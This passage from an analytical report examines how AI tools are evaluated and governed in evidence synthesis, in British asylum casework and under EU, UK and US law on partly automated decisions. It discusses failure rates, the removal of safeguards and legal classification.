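| 2 large trials | 1,200 of 10,000 (12.0%) | 1,000 of 10,000 (10.0%) |
| All 40 | 1,352 of 11,900 (11.4%) | 1,190 of 11,900 (10.0%) |

A review that misses the two large trials finds that the drug causes a statistically significant reduction in deaths, when the full evidence shows a statistically significant increase. The screening score is 95% in both examples.

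The second example is extreme, since experts in the field would probably notice that two trials of 10,000 patients were missing. Small reviews are a more realistic worry. With five relevant trials and 95% sensitivity, the chance of missing at least one is about 23%, and one trial can easily provide a third of the evidence. The missing trials may also have something in common. If an AI tends to overlook trials whose abstracts mention only side effects, the pooled result will make the drug look safer than it is, however many trials the review includes.

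### Comparing the conclusions

Evaluators therefore need to compare the final results as well as score each stage. Cao and colleagues did this by using otto-SR to reproduce and update the main analyses of 12 Cochrane reviews, starting from 146,276 records. Two people reviewed every discrepancy. The system wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review, though the spread of the figures implies that it wrongly excluded at least one study in about three of the 12 reviews. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. Some of the extra studies may have been published after the original reviews, but the project page describes a median of two per review as likely oversights.

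Of the 12 reviews, two had results that became statistically significant and one had a result that stopped being significant. This is the study's most useful finding, because no screening or extraction score could have predicted it. It also suggests that published reviews are an unreliable standard for judging the final answer, since the new results may well be better.

The comparison has two important limits. First, it counts changes in statistical significance, which can come from a tiny shift near the usual cut-off, and doesn't show whether a guideline panel would have recommended anything different. Second, two people verified the outputs behind the pooled results, according to the revised abstract, although the original said that language models could conduct reviews "autonomously". *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, conference abstract, May 2026) still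 calls the performance "superhuman". Researchers could separate the AI's contribution from the checkers' by pooling the results once from the unchecked outputs and once from the checked ones.

Anyone comparing an AI's conclusions with a published review's would also need to know how much two human teams differ. Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues set up a suitable test in *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*. Specialists repeated the searches and the pooling of results for 10 published reviews, initially without seeing the original results. If an AI's conclusions differ from a published review's no more often than a second human team's do, the difference is a poor reason to reject the AI.

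### What Cochrane and its partners leave to people

Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence support the RAISE recommendations (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis). Their joint position, set out by Flemyng and colleagues, is that review authors may use AI if they can show it won't compromise the rigour or integrity of the review. They remain responsible for everything in the review, must oversee the AI, and must report any use that makes or suggests a judgment. The reasons for these conditions include invented content, hidden bias and opaque commercial products whose makers often don't publish proper tests.

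The 2026 edition of RAISE sorts uses of AI into five categories, which Cochrane reproduces, ranging from "acceptable for use" to "not acceptable for use". The three in between require people to check all the output, test the AI within their own review, or treat its output only as a supplement. Flemyng says in *Right tool, right job* that the current advice for every tool based on a language model is to "proceed with mitigations". This means that review authors either check the outputs themselves or show that the tool works on their review.

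Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis* summarises the guidance by stage. Nested Knowledge sells a review tool and stresses that the interpretation is its own. Review authors should test AI screening within the review, have people check extracted data, and use AI ratings of bias only to supplement human ones. They may use ordinary statistical software to pool results by formula, but using a language model to combine results across studies is "not acceptable". Thomas and Hair give the reason in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, writing that "Summarisation is not synthesis." A model can write a fluent summary of several trials without deciding, as a reviewer must, whether they are similar enough to combine and whether the result survives reasonable changes to the analysis.

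People also still rate the certainty of evidence, commonly with a system called GRADE. Researchers building an AI tool for GRADE wrote for the EBHC Conference that AI can't yet replace the "context-sensitive deliberation" involved, and that reviewers must specify and check a great deal.

Cochrane's editor-in-chief adds that people are needed to define a meaningful question and judge what the findings imply for patients. The article also reports that, so far, the whole process takes longer with AI, because both the tools and the people need long training. otto-SR reran its 12 reviews in two days, but that includes only the software's work.

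Nobody has yet agreed on what score is good enough. Cochrane is trying out limits in a study called CESAR, which Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues (2026), in *Cochrane evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)*, modelled on drug trials that can drop a failing treatment partway through. It compares the usual work of two people with semi-automated and fully automated versions of the same tasks, in live updates of Cochrane reviews. Flemyng gives the rules for dropping a tool:

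| Measure | Drop the tool if its score is | Or if even the optimistic end of the 95% confidence interval is |
|---|---|---|
| Screening sensitivity | below 80% | below 95% |
| Specificity (full papers only) | below 50% | below 60% |
| Extraction sensitivity | below 92% | below 97% |
| Major extraction errors | above 3% | above 2% |

These limits only rule out bad tools. A tool that found 36 of 40 relevant trials would pass, because 90% is above the minimum and the confidence interval extends past 95%. Yet it would have missed four trials, and the drug example shows that missing two can be enough to affect a review.

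CESAR should also provide more independent evidence than Cao and colleagues, who tested a system they had built themselves. Flemyng lists performance claims based solely on developers' own studies as a reason not to use a tool. But independence is hard to achieve in this field. One of the two tools in CESAR comes from Nested Knowledge, whose developers wrote a paper about it that a Cochrane journal retracted over conflicts of interest, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Disappointed’: Cochrane journal asked researchers to publish article, then retracted it*. In *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, Gartlehner discloses that RTI International, one of his two institutions, owns a stake in the company, though he has no personal financial interest.

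CESAR's most useful planned analysis will trace how errors affect the pooled results and the certainty ratings. The University for Continuing Education Krems, which leads the project, scheduled it to finish on 30 November 2026. The project covers only about 15 reviews, so even if no conclusion changes, the true rate of changed conclusions could be as high as 18%.

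## AI in British asylum decisions, from pilot to daily use

Cochrane is still trying out AI tools on about 15 reviews before deciding how far to trust them. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has already given two AI tools to all its asylum caseworkers. Each tool does one sub-task, and a caseworker makes the decision. The Home Office published its trials of both tools in April 2025, and campaigners published figures from daily use in October 2026, so readers can compare a pilot with the daily use that followed.

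### Two sub-tasks in a longer job

At the main asylum interview, a caseworker asks the claimant what happened to her and why she fears going home. The transcript can run to more than 50 pages. A caseworker then weighs the account against official information about the country and grants or refuses asylum.

*Asylum Case Summarisation* summarises the interview transcript. *Asylum Policy Search* is a chat tool that finds and summarises passages in the Home Office's notes on conditions in each country. According to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a report by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, both tools run on GPT-4o, which was released in 2024. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but the Home Office would have to test them again.

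Neither tool decides whether to believe the claimant, and neither can make up for a poor interview. If nobody asked a claimant about her second arrest, even a perfectly accurate summary will leave it out. Tuckett, the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, found in *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026) that poor interviews were common. His inspectors examined 102 case files and found interviews that had not properly explored important facts, and caseworkers who asked claimants to keep their answers short.

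### The pilots

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a separate pilot for each tool. In each pilot, some caseworkers used the tool while others in the same offices did not, and both groups logged their cases.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May to June, then September to October | October to December |
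| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes (32%) | 37 minutes |
| Survey replies analysed | 26 | 39 |
| Respondents who would keep using it | 65% | 54% |

The policy search tool saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 minutes when the caseworker wrote the decision. Adding the other tool's saving brings the total to about an hour per case, but the two tools were piloted in different offices, so the pilots did not measure the effect of using both.

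Technical specialists, who normally support caseworkers and check their work, read every interview summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Of the caseworkers who used the rest, 23% were not fully confident in their content. Ministers and critics both quote this figure, but the survey had only 26 replies, so it seems to represent about six people, and the true share could be from 11% to 42%.

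Only 42% of respondents thought the summaries gave the right amount of information. The summaries also didn't show where in the transcript each point came from, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. Some caseworkers said this removed most of the time saving. That is plausible, since a caseworker may have to search 50 pages to check one sentence.

Users of policy search were more satisfied with its answers. They reported that it gave enough information and references for 82% of queries, and 79% of survey respondents were confident that it represented the country notes accurately. Some users still saw no advantage over searching the notes themselves.

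Reviewers assessed decision quality by scoring a small selection, or *dip-sample*, from each group. About the same proportion of decisions passed with and without each tool, and none of the reasons for failing a decision were related to the summary tool. The Home Office concluded that neither tool appeared to affect decision quality.

### What the result on decision quality covers

For summaries, this conclusion applies only to those left after specialists had removed the faulty ones. Suppose one faulty summary in ten leads to a wrong decision. With 9% of summaries faulty, daily use would produce nine wrong decisions per 1,000 claims. The pilot would have recorded no such decisions, because the faulty summaries never reached a caseworker.

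The filter may also have made the comparison unfair. When specialists removed a summary, the case left the pilot and went through the ordinary process. If the AI's summaries were worst for long or confusing interviews, the group with summaries lost some of its hardest cases and the comparison group did not. A saving of 23 minutes, or 32%, implies that the comparison group spent about 72 minutes on each transcript. If the hardest 9% of that group's cases took twice as long as the others, its average without them would have been 66 minutes, so removing hard cases would account for about six of the 23 minutes saved.

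The pilot was also too small to detect a modest change in quality. Inspectors calculated from Home Office records that in the year to March 2025, which includes the pilots, 51% of decisions were satisfactory. Another 42% had serious errors but probably the right outcome, and 7% were classed as wrong. Even if reviewers had scored all 429 decisions in the summary pilot, the share of satisfactory decisions could have differed by up to 11 percentage points through chance. The share of wrong decisions could have differed by about six points, so it could nearly have doubled without anyone being able to tell.

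The reviewers scored only some of the 429 decisions, and the Home Office did not publish how many. Its routine checks at the time aimed to cover 3.5% of decisions. At that rate, the reviewers would have scored about 12 decisions made with summaries and three made without, though the Home Office may well have checked more for the pilot.

There are also doubts about the pilot's quality scores, which came from Calibre, the system where the Home Office records its quality checks. For the year to October 2025, Tuckett's inspectors calculated from Calibre data that 54% of decisions were satisfactory, but the Home Office's analysis gave 62%, and nobody could reconcile the two. Senior caseworkers also check the technical specialists' work, and only 38% of their checks on decisions had a satisfactory result. A noisy measure makes a real difference between two groups harder to detect.

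The Home Office held 11 interviews with decision-makers to find out whether the summaries influenced their decisions. Nobody thought that a summary had affected their decision or could have, since it replaced no stage of the process. This is weak evidence because people are poor judges of what has swayed them, which is why experiments on over-reliance measure what people do when the AI is wrong. The pilot could have included such a test fairly easily. Specialists had already identified the faulty summaries and could have given some to caseworkers on closed files to see who noticed the faults.

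The Home Office was fairly open about most of these limits. In its evaluation, it said that the offices were not representative, the data were self-reported, and the numbers were too small to test for different effects on different groups of claimants. It recommended fixing the tools' limitations before a full rollout, monitoring the tools closely in the early stages, and evaluating them fully after deployment.

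### Policy search in use

All asylum caseworkers had access to policy search by July 2025. Tuckett devotes one paragraph to AI and describes the tool's effectiveness and reliability as "varied". In a survey of 252 caseworkers the same month, 38% had used policy search, 2% had used the summaries and 15% had used other AI tools. Among those with a view on the AI tools they had used, about half agreed that the information was accurate and relevant, and 15% disagreed. Only 40% agreed that the tools had made them more productive, fewer than one would expect if most were saving 37 minutes a case. But the question covered every AI tool, and many caseworkers had only just received policy search.

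Inspectors also found that some staff had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot improperly in decision letters and interviews. Managers said they had dealt with these cases. A test of the approved tools does not cover AI that caseworkers use on their own initiative, so an office has to find out what its staff use.

A search tool that worked well in a pilot can become less reliable as country information and the notes behind the tool change. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out that the notes are slow to update and are themselves summaries, so the tool produces "summaries of summaries". The pilot's users could at most compare an answer with the country note, so an answer that faithfully repeated an outdated note would still look accurate.

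In April 2026 a minister told Parliament that specialists were still testing policy search. The Electronic Immigration Network (EIN), which publishes news and information on immigration law, reports in *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* that by August his successor had confirmed that the testing had stopped. The article adds that policy search has no regular quality checks equivalent to those for summaries.

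*Une Marocaine demande l'asile, Londres lui oppose un rapport fantôme* (Betty de G., 2026) reports that the Home Office refused asylum to a Moroccan woman and her child, citing an official note that supposedly said they could return safely. A senior judge found that the note had probably never existed. This doesn't implicate policy search, since people can also cite documents that don't exist. The Home Office requires caseworkers who use policy search to open the full note, which would catch this kind of error if they did it.

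### Summaries go live without the filter

In April 2026 an MP asked the Home Office what it knew about the accuracy of its AI tools. Alex Norris, then the responsible minister, replied on 20 April with the pilot's figures, including the 9% and the 23%. Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026) reproduces his reply. The Home Office made the summaries available to caseworkers on 27 April.

In another question, an MP asked how the Home Office would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. Norris replied on 28 April, also on Parallel Parliament, that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide, and that the Home Office was setting up ongoing evaluation and ways to report errors. He did not mention any check on summaries before caseworkers receive them.

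The pilot depended on a specialist reading each summary first. The Home Office removed that safeguard for daily use, so the caseworker is now the only person certain to see the summary, and she may see it before she has read or reread the transcript.

### Forty-five failures in 203 summaries

Specialists have since checked a sample of summaries from daily use. The results come from a reply to a freedom of information request, one of several sources Open Rights Group used during six months of gathering information about the tools. It also used letters from Norris in June and his successor, Anna Turley, in August, and two MPs helped by putting 11 written questions to ministers. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that of the 203 summaries checked, 139 passed and 45, or 22%, failed. Specialists may have flagged the other 19 for a second opinion,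 because both failed and flagged summaries go to a second review. Reviewers had looked at 56 summaries in this way, and 30 of them failed again.

Open Rights Group gives two failure rates, 22% after the first check and 15% (30 of 203) after the second. If the specialists picked the 203 at random, the true rate is probably between 17% and 28% on the first check and between 11% and 20% on the second. The second check cleared 26 of the 56 summaries, which suggests specialists often disagree about what counts as a failure.

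But it isn't clear that the specialists picked the summaries at random. The Home Office has refused to explain how it tests the tools for quality, according to Open Rights Group. If the specialists chose summaries that had already attracted complaints, 22% is too high for summaries in general. If they took them from a few well-run offices, 22% could be too low. The confidence intervals account only for chance variation in a random sample, not for either of these biases.

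Both rates are above the pilot's 9%, but the standard has changed. The increase might still mean that the tool does worse in daily use, as Open Rights Group suggests. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or had missing information. In daily use, a summary fails if it is "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scores 2 or below for factual consistency. Another of the marking form's five criteria, relevance, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but as Illingworth points out, a poor relevance score can't make a summary fail.

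An accurate but vague summary could therefore have passed the pilot and fail now. A summary that omits the claimant's arrest but is otherwise accurate should have been removed in the pilot, but could pass now unless the specialist decides that the omission makes it useless. The change could raise or lower the failure rate. Specialists could find out which by marking a batch of the pilot's summaries, including those they rejected, on the new form.

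Leaving relevance out of the pass mark is a bad choice for this sub-task because a caseworker is less likely to notice an omission than a wrong date. Similarly, medical reviewers rarely recover a trial that was wrongly excluded.

### How much 203 summaries can tell

Critics also object that specialists checked only about 0.3% of the summaries. That figure is a rough estimate, because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries it produced between April and July. It is based on an average of 17,515 cases handled per month over four months, or about 70,000 cases. But the tool went live only at the end of April, so three months would be fairer, giving about 52,500 cases and a share of 0.4%. Some of the cases handled may also not have had a new summary.

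A random sample of 203 summaries gives practically the same precision for the overall failure rate whether it comes from 7,000 summaries or 70,000. But it is too small to study particular groups, and the AI may do worse with interviews held through an interpreter or with unusual claims. If the sample included ten summaries of interviews in a certain language and none failed, the true failure rate for that language could still be as high as 26%.

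Caseworkers can report bad summaries to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Suppose the tool produced only 10,000 summaries in that period and 15% were bad. Caseworkers would have received 1,500 bad summaries and reported fewer than one in 200. They may have noticed many of the others but not reported them, since writing to an inbox takes time and doesn't benefit them. The Home Office therefore can't use the small number of reports as evidence that the summaries are good.

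### Can caseworkers save the time and still read everything?

The Home Office's main defence is that the tools only assist caseworkers. It says caseworkers can't use them to decide a claim, must read all the evidence, and are responsible for the decision. Its quality checks cover whether the caseworker considered every document submitted in support of the claim. It also logs every policy search query so that someone can investigate mistakes later. The Cabinet Office's evaluation experts reviewed and agreed the pilots' methods.

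Illingworth argues that this defence conflicts with the claimed benefit. The 23 minutes are time spent reading transcripts, so caseworkers save them only to the extent that they read the summary instead. The argument is strong but not quite conclusive, because someone who knows the outline of a story can read the full version faster, and the pilot's users described the summary as a refresher.

The effect of an AI summary probably depends on whether the caseworker reading it also held the interview. In the inspectors' survey, 73% of caseworkers said they always or often used an "interview-decide" model in their unit, which presumably means that the same person interviews the claimant and decides the claim. A caseworker who wrote the transcript herself last week can skim it without losing much. One who takes over a colleague's file has only the documents, so the summary could influence how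 she reads the rest of them. The Home Office did not report time savings separately for these two situations, although its case logs might make that possible.

Caseworkers also work under heavy pressure. In the survey, 86% disagreed that their targets were at the right level, and 84% thought that senior managers put quantity first. The Home Office had raised productivity targets that same month. Between April 2024 and May 2025, caseworkers left at an annual rate of 42%, typically after about 11 months in the job. These conditions make careful checking difficult, and any time the summaries save could easily go towards meeting higher targets.

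Alsherif and Deen (2026) add in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that caseworkers don't have to check the AI's output against the original. This is compatible with the minister's statement that they must read all the evidence, because a caseworker can read the whole transcript and the whole summary without comparing them. They might then miss that the summary has turned "they threatened to arrest me" into an arrest.

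It isn't clear that the tools have sped up the system, either, since a saving of 23 minutes is small compared with the weeks or months a file can wait. Open Rights Group found, as EIN reports, that from April 2026 the Home Office made about 42% fewer initial decisions per month than in the same period of 2025, and took 29% longer between interview and decision. Staff losses, changing priorities or many other factors could explain this, so the figures don't show that AI slowed the work down.

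### The legal argument

In March 2026 Open Rights Group published a legal opinion it had commissioned from the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, who concluded that parts of the Home Office's use of the tools are likely to be unlawful. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* summarises their reasoning, which begins with the fact that both tools write new text. Unlike a tool that only sorts documents and leaves the claimant's words intact, these tools determine which facts the caseworker reads first and may filter out crucial ones.

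The barristers think several legal duties follow from this. A caseworker has to take all relevant evidence into account, and there is "a significant risk" that she won't if she relies on a summary. A decision based on a wrong summary could rest on a material error of fact. British public bodies must also make reasonable enquiries before they act, a requirement known as the *Tameside* duty after a 1976 court case. The barristers say the Home Office may therefore have to investigate how accurate the tools are, how they affect decisions, whether they disadvantage certain groups, and whether a method without AI would save as much time. The pilots addressed some of these questions, but for the reasons above they provide little evidence about unfiltered summaries.

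The barristers also argue that claimants have a right to know that the Home Office is using AI and to see the output. They think this applies most strongly to interview summaries, because the claimant is well placed to correct them. Suppose a claimant gives the wrong year for an arrest on page 12 of the transcript and corrects herself on page 31. If the summary lists the two years as a contradiction, she could quickly explain it, but she never sees the summary. Showing claimants their summaries would help catch such errors, although it would take time and some claimants would need a translation.

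The opinion is legal advice published by a campaigning client, and a court might give more weight to the requirement to read everything. The Home Office says its equality assessments show that the tools comply with the law, but it has not published the assessments, so outsiders can't check the claim. According to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, the Home Office gives claimants no details of its processes or tools, and adding AI has not changed this. This position is consistent, but it doesn't address the barristers' point that AI output, unlike a filing system, can contain mistakes about the claimant's own story.

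Outsiders have had limited success in getting more information. The Home Office has refused to release the instructions it gives the summarising model. ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), a decision by Britain's information regulator, upheld the department's refusal to disclose details of how it evaluated the pilots. The regulator accepted exemptions for government policy-making and for information that others had provided in confidence. The decision concerns only what the Home Office must legally disclose, so it is not evidence about the quality of the evaluation.

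### The evaluation that is still missing

Before the summaries went live, the same answer on Parallel Parliament included a promise of follow-up evaluations "in due course". In October 2026, Illingworth wrote that the Home Office had published an evaluation of the pilot but not of the rollout. Open Rights Group reported that nobody had independently inspected the tools and that the Home Office had no plans for an independent audit, on the grounds that the tools were still at an early stage. The group wants the borders inspector to investigate. Tuckett's report came out in June 2026, but his inspectors had finished gathering evidence in December 2025, months before most caseworkers had summaries.

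Comparing decisions before and after the summaries arrived may become difficult, because the Home Office is also changing how it reports decision quality. It delayed publishing its 2024/25 figures while it reviewed the method, according to Parallel Parliament. Tuckett reports a plan to describe decisions with serious errors but probably the right outcome as "correct decisions with errors". These made up 40% of decisions in the year to October 2025. If they now count as correct, published decision quality could jump in the same year that the summaries arrived.

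A randomised comparison would avoid this problem, and the Home Office already does most of the checking it would require. In the year to October 2025, it scored about 3,000 decisions from the core asylum offices in routine checks and classed 6% as wrong. It could provide summaries for a random half of cases, withhold them for the rest, and check both groups in the same way. With about 1,200 scored decisions in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong decisions from 6% to 9%. Specialists could also grade the summaries in the first group, without removing any, to see whether wrong decisions were more common where the summaries were bad.

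## How the law treats an AI system that does only part of a decision

The Home Office defends its asylum tools by saying that they only assist caseworkers, who read the evidence and decide. A company selling a similar tool in the European Union could use much the same argument to avoid the rules for *high-risk* systems in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. High-risk uses include examining asylum claims, assessing who qualifies for essential public benefits and helping judges interpret facts and law. *Providers*, who supply such systems, and *deployers*, who use them, have extra duties, such as assessing risks and arranging human oversight. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that do only a limited part of the work.

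### Four ways out of the high-risk class

The official text on the European Commission's *Article 6* page lists four kinds of task, any one of which can take a system out of the high-risk class. The examples below come mostly from the Act's preamble.

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a text.
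- It detects patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's inconsistent grading, and doesn't replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files.

None of these applies to a system that performs *profiling*, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as her health or reliability. An AI that used the warehouse worker's file to predict whether she would recover would be profiling her, but one that copied out her diagnosis and its date probably would not be.

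The idea behind all four is that such tasks normally do not materially influence a decision. The Act's preamble applies this test to both human and automated decisions, so having an officer sign the letter is not a defence.

The provider judges for itself whether its system is exempt, but it has to write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can overrule that judgment, and they can impose penalties if the provider misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

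### What the Commission's draft adds

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, gives the most detailed reading of these conditions. Consultation on the draft closed on 23 July, and in September the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page still described it as awaiting formal adoption. *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a blog post by the software vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

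The Act changed in July 2026, but the amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), added paragraphs to Article 6 and left the four conditions unchanged. It also delayed the duties, which will now apply to asylum, benefit and court systems from 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

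The European Commission reads the exemptions narrowly. A tool for visa applications can scan documents, put them in fixed folders such as "identity documents" and mark exact duplicates and still be exempt. It loses the exemption if it also labels documents "useful" or "less useful", because that is a value judgment that could influence the person reading the file. Similarly, giving an official general information, such as the legal provisions on a type of benefit, counts as a preparatory task, but making a specific recommendation or evaluating the case does not.

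Adding a human does not change a system's risk class. The class depends on the system's *intended purpose*, which the provider sets out in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not keep a system out of the high-risk class if the rest of the marketing promotes those uses. An office that buys a general-purpose chatbot and uses it to assess benefit claims has changed the chatbot's intended purpose, and may unintentionally take on a provider's obligations.

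The Commission does allow the human role to count as evidence that a task is procedural or preparatory, and some of its examples depend heavily on it. In one, which is very close to the warehouse worker's claim, an AI summarises medical reports for an official who grants or refuses healthcare benefits. The Commission considers the AI exempt because it only summarises and the official must review the relevant information in the reports. In another, an AI transcribes and summarises a conversation between an official and an applicant, and is exempt if the official was present and can check the summary.

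The second example makes more sense than the first, because an official who took part in the conversation can check the summary against her own memory. The first has the same weakness as the Home Office's defence of its interview summaries, because both assume that the official will do checks that the tool gives her a reason to skip.

### Summaries and translations in asylum and court cases

In asylum cases, the European Commission counts early steps as part of examining a claim if they bear on the decision, including analysing an interview or information about a country. A tool that only shows word-for-word differences between two statements can be exempt, but not if it identifies which differences matter for the claimant's credibility. An AI that lists all the location data on a claimant's phone without prioritising any of it can also be exempt, but one that uses the phone to test her account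 of her route is high-risk.

Transcribing interviews, translating the transcripts and writing "neutral summaries" all count as preparatory. A summariser loses the exemption if it adds anything the claimant did not say, assesses her credibility or connects her statements to the legal rules. Britain is outside the EU, but the Home Office's interview summaries would probably qualify for the exemption if they are as neutral as intended.

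It is hard to say what a neutral summary is, though. A tool that organises an asylum file must not rank documents by importance or omit any, yet a summary that reduces 50 pages to one has to leave out nearly everything and treat some statements as more important than others. The Home Office's own specialists often disagreed about whether a summary was good enough. It is also unclear whether a tool's class changes when its language model invents a detail by mistake. The class depends on intended purpose, so an occasional invention presumably doesn't change it, but a provider that knows its product regularly invents details would have a weaker case.

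Transcribing a court hearing and building a chronology from the evidence both fall outside the high-risk use. The Commission says its conclusion on transcripts could differ if an AI also summarises them or selects the key arguments. A summary of an asylum interview may therefore be exempt while a summary of court testimony is not, although both can shape what the decision-maker notices.

An AI's legal classification also depends on whether it works before or after the person deciding. An AI that drafts a judgment is high-risk, but one that compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and lists factual questions she hasn't addressed can be exempt, as long as it doesn't suggest the answers. A benefit office could copy this design by having the officer write her decision before the AI checks it. However, the legally easier design isn't necessarily more accurate. In both of the medical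 studies by Cabitza and colleagues that tested the order, people were more accurate when they saw the AI's answer first.

### The benefit office's five sub-tasks

The table applies these examples to the invented benefit office. Some of the examples come from asylum and court work, so a regulator might not apply them to benefit decisions in exactly the same way.

| Sub-task | A version that is probably exempt by itself | A version that is probably high-risk |
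|---|---|---|
| Extract facts | Copy out dated statements with their pages | Mark each statement as useful or less useful |
| Find the applicable rules | List the provisions for this type of benefit | Explain how they apply to this claimant |
| List contradictions | Show word-for-word differences between statements | Pick out differences that cast doubt on her account |
| Build a timeline | Put events in date order | Flag gaps that call for further investigation |
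| Draft a summary | Summarise the medical reports neutrally | Set out the evidence for and against each legal condition |

An officer would usually find the versions on the right more useful. The summary the office specified, with every point for and against the claim, is already closer to the right-hand column. Its list of contradictions may be too, because recognising that two statements disagree about the same ability takes more than comparing words.

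The office probably couldn't treat its AI as five exempt systems, even if all five outputs stayed in the middle column. Under the draft, "split architectures are assessed as a whole". If several AI systems form part of a larger one and their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person, they count as a single system, and an exemption for one component no longer applies. In the office's case, the extraction feeds into the timeline and both feed into the summary, which is evidence that the components form a single system.

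The European Commission gives a similar example for courts that handle many near-identical cases. One module extracts the relevant facts from each claim and groups similar claims. Another finds earlier decisions in similar cases, and a third suggests text for the new decision. The first module could be exempt by itself as a preparatory task, but the combination is high-risk.

A component can stay exempt if it is "genuinely separable" and doesn't structure or feed outputs that materially influence the case. The law firm Freshfields calls this exemption a limited carve-out. A tool that books appointments would easily qualify, but one that extracts facts for an AI-written summary would not.

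### Evasion and overreach

The rule on split systems reflects a fear that regulators who looked at one module at a time might miss the recommendation the whole system makes. Suppose a company wants to sell software that recommends which claims officers should refuse, and divides it into three modules. The first extracts facts, the second matches them to the conditions for the benefit, and the third counts how many conditions the claimant meets. Taken alone, counting sounds like a narrow procedural task, but the officer learns from the count that the claimant has met two conditions out of three.

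In 2023, before the Act became law, more than 100 civil society organisations asked the EU's legislators to remove the exemption, arguing that it let developers decide whether the rules applied to them. The provider still makes the first judgment under the final Act. The database helps outsiders find exempt systems, but a short entry about "preparatory summaries" wouldn't show how officers use them.

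The opposite complaint is that a broad reading burdens harmless tools. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), a law firm's note to businesses, warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect and comes with its own obligations. The word "feed" in the draft is a problem because almost everything in a digital office feeds something else. A program that turns scanned letters into text could lose its exemption because a high-risk summariser later reads the text.

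The broad reading could also discourage good design. An office that splits its work into five checkable outputs gets no legal benefit from it, and may have to prepare more documents than if it bought one tool that produces a recommendation directly from the file. The office might instead buy five stand-alone tools from different suppliers to keep them legally separate, and then nobody may be responsible for testing how outputs pass from one tool to the next.

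The Commission is right to look at the whole system, because parts that each work as specified can still produce a bad result together, as Leveson argues about accidents. The objection to this approach is strongest for generic tools such as text recognition. The final guidelines could address much of this objection by stating how much a component must influence the later output before it counts as part of the high-risk system.

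### How other laws draw the line

EU data protection law reached a similar result. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on people. A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it a score for her. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled (case C-634/21) that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused loans to almost every consumer with an insufficient score.

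The court was worried that if only the bank had made a decision, the woman would have had to ask it to explain a score it had not calculated, while the agency that had calculated the score owed her less. The ruling concerned a score, so it isn't clear that a written summary with no score or recommendation would count as a decision. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act did not change Article 22 of the GDPR, though the Commission had separately proposed rewording it in November 2025.

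Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. For significant decisions of this kind, people have rights to information, to human intervention and to contest the outcome. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. These provisions took effect in February 2026. The public-law duties that barristers have raised about the Home Office's asylum tools are separate, and can apply even when a caseworker is fully involved.

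The corresponding rule for American federal agencies is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's budget office issued in April 2025. It treats AI as "high-impact" when its output is a "principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must then test the system before using it, assess its impact and monitor it. The memorandum replaced one from the previous administration but kept the phrase "principal basis".

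| Rule | What it turns on | The question for the benefit office |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | What the provider intends the system to do | Do the outputs, taken together, evaluate the claim or steer the officer? |
| SCHUFA ruling | How strongly the decision-maker relies on the score | Does a bad score nearly always lead to a refusal? |
| UK data act | Whether a person takes a meaningful part | Does the officer really consider the claim herself? |
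| US memorandum M-25-21 | How central the output is | Is the AI's output a principal basis for the decision, or one minor input? |

A tool could fall under one rule and not another. If the AI writes a neutral summary and the officer refuses the claim after reading only that, the provider might still have a good argument for exemption under Article 6(3), because it meant the summary to be an aid. In Britain the same decision might lack meaningful human involvement, and in an American agency the summary would look very much like a principal basis for the decision. The "principal basis" test is probably the easiest to avoid, since an office can point to the other documents in the file, though that argument is weak if nobody opens them.

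### Measuring influence

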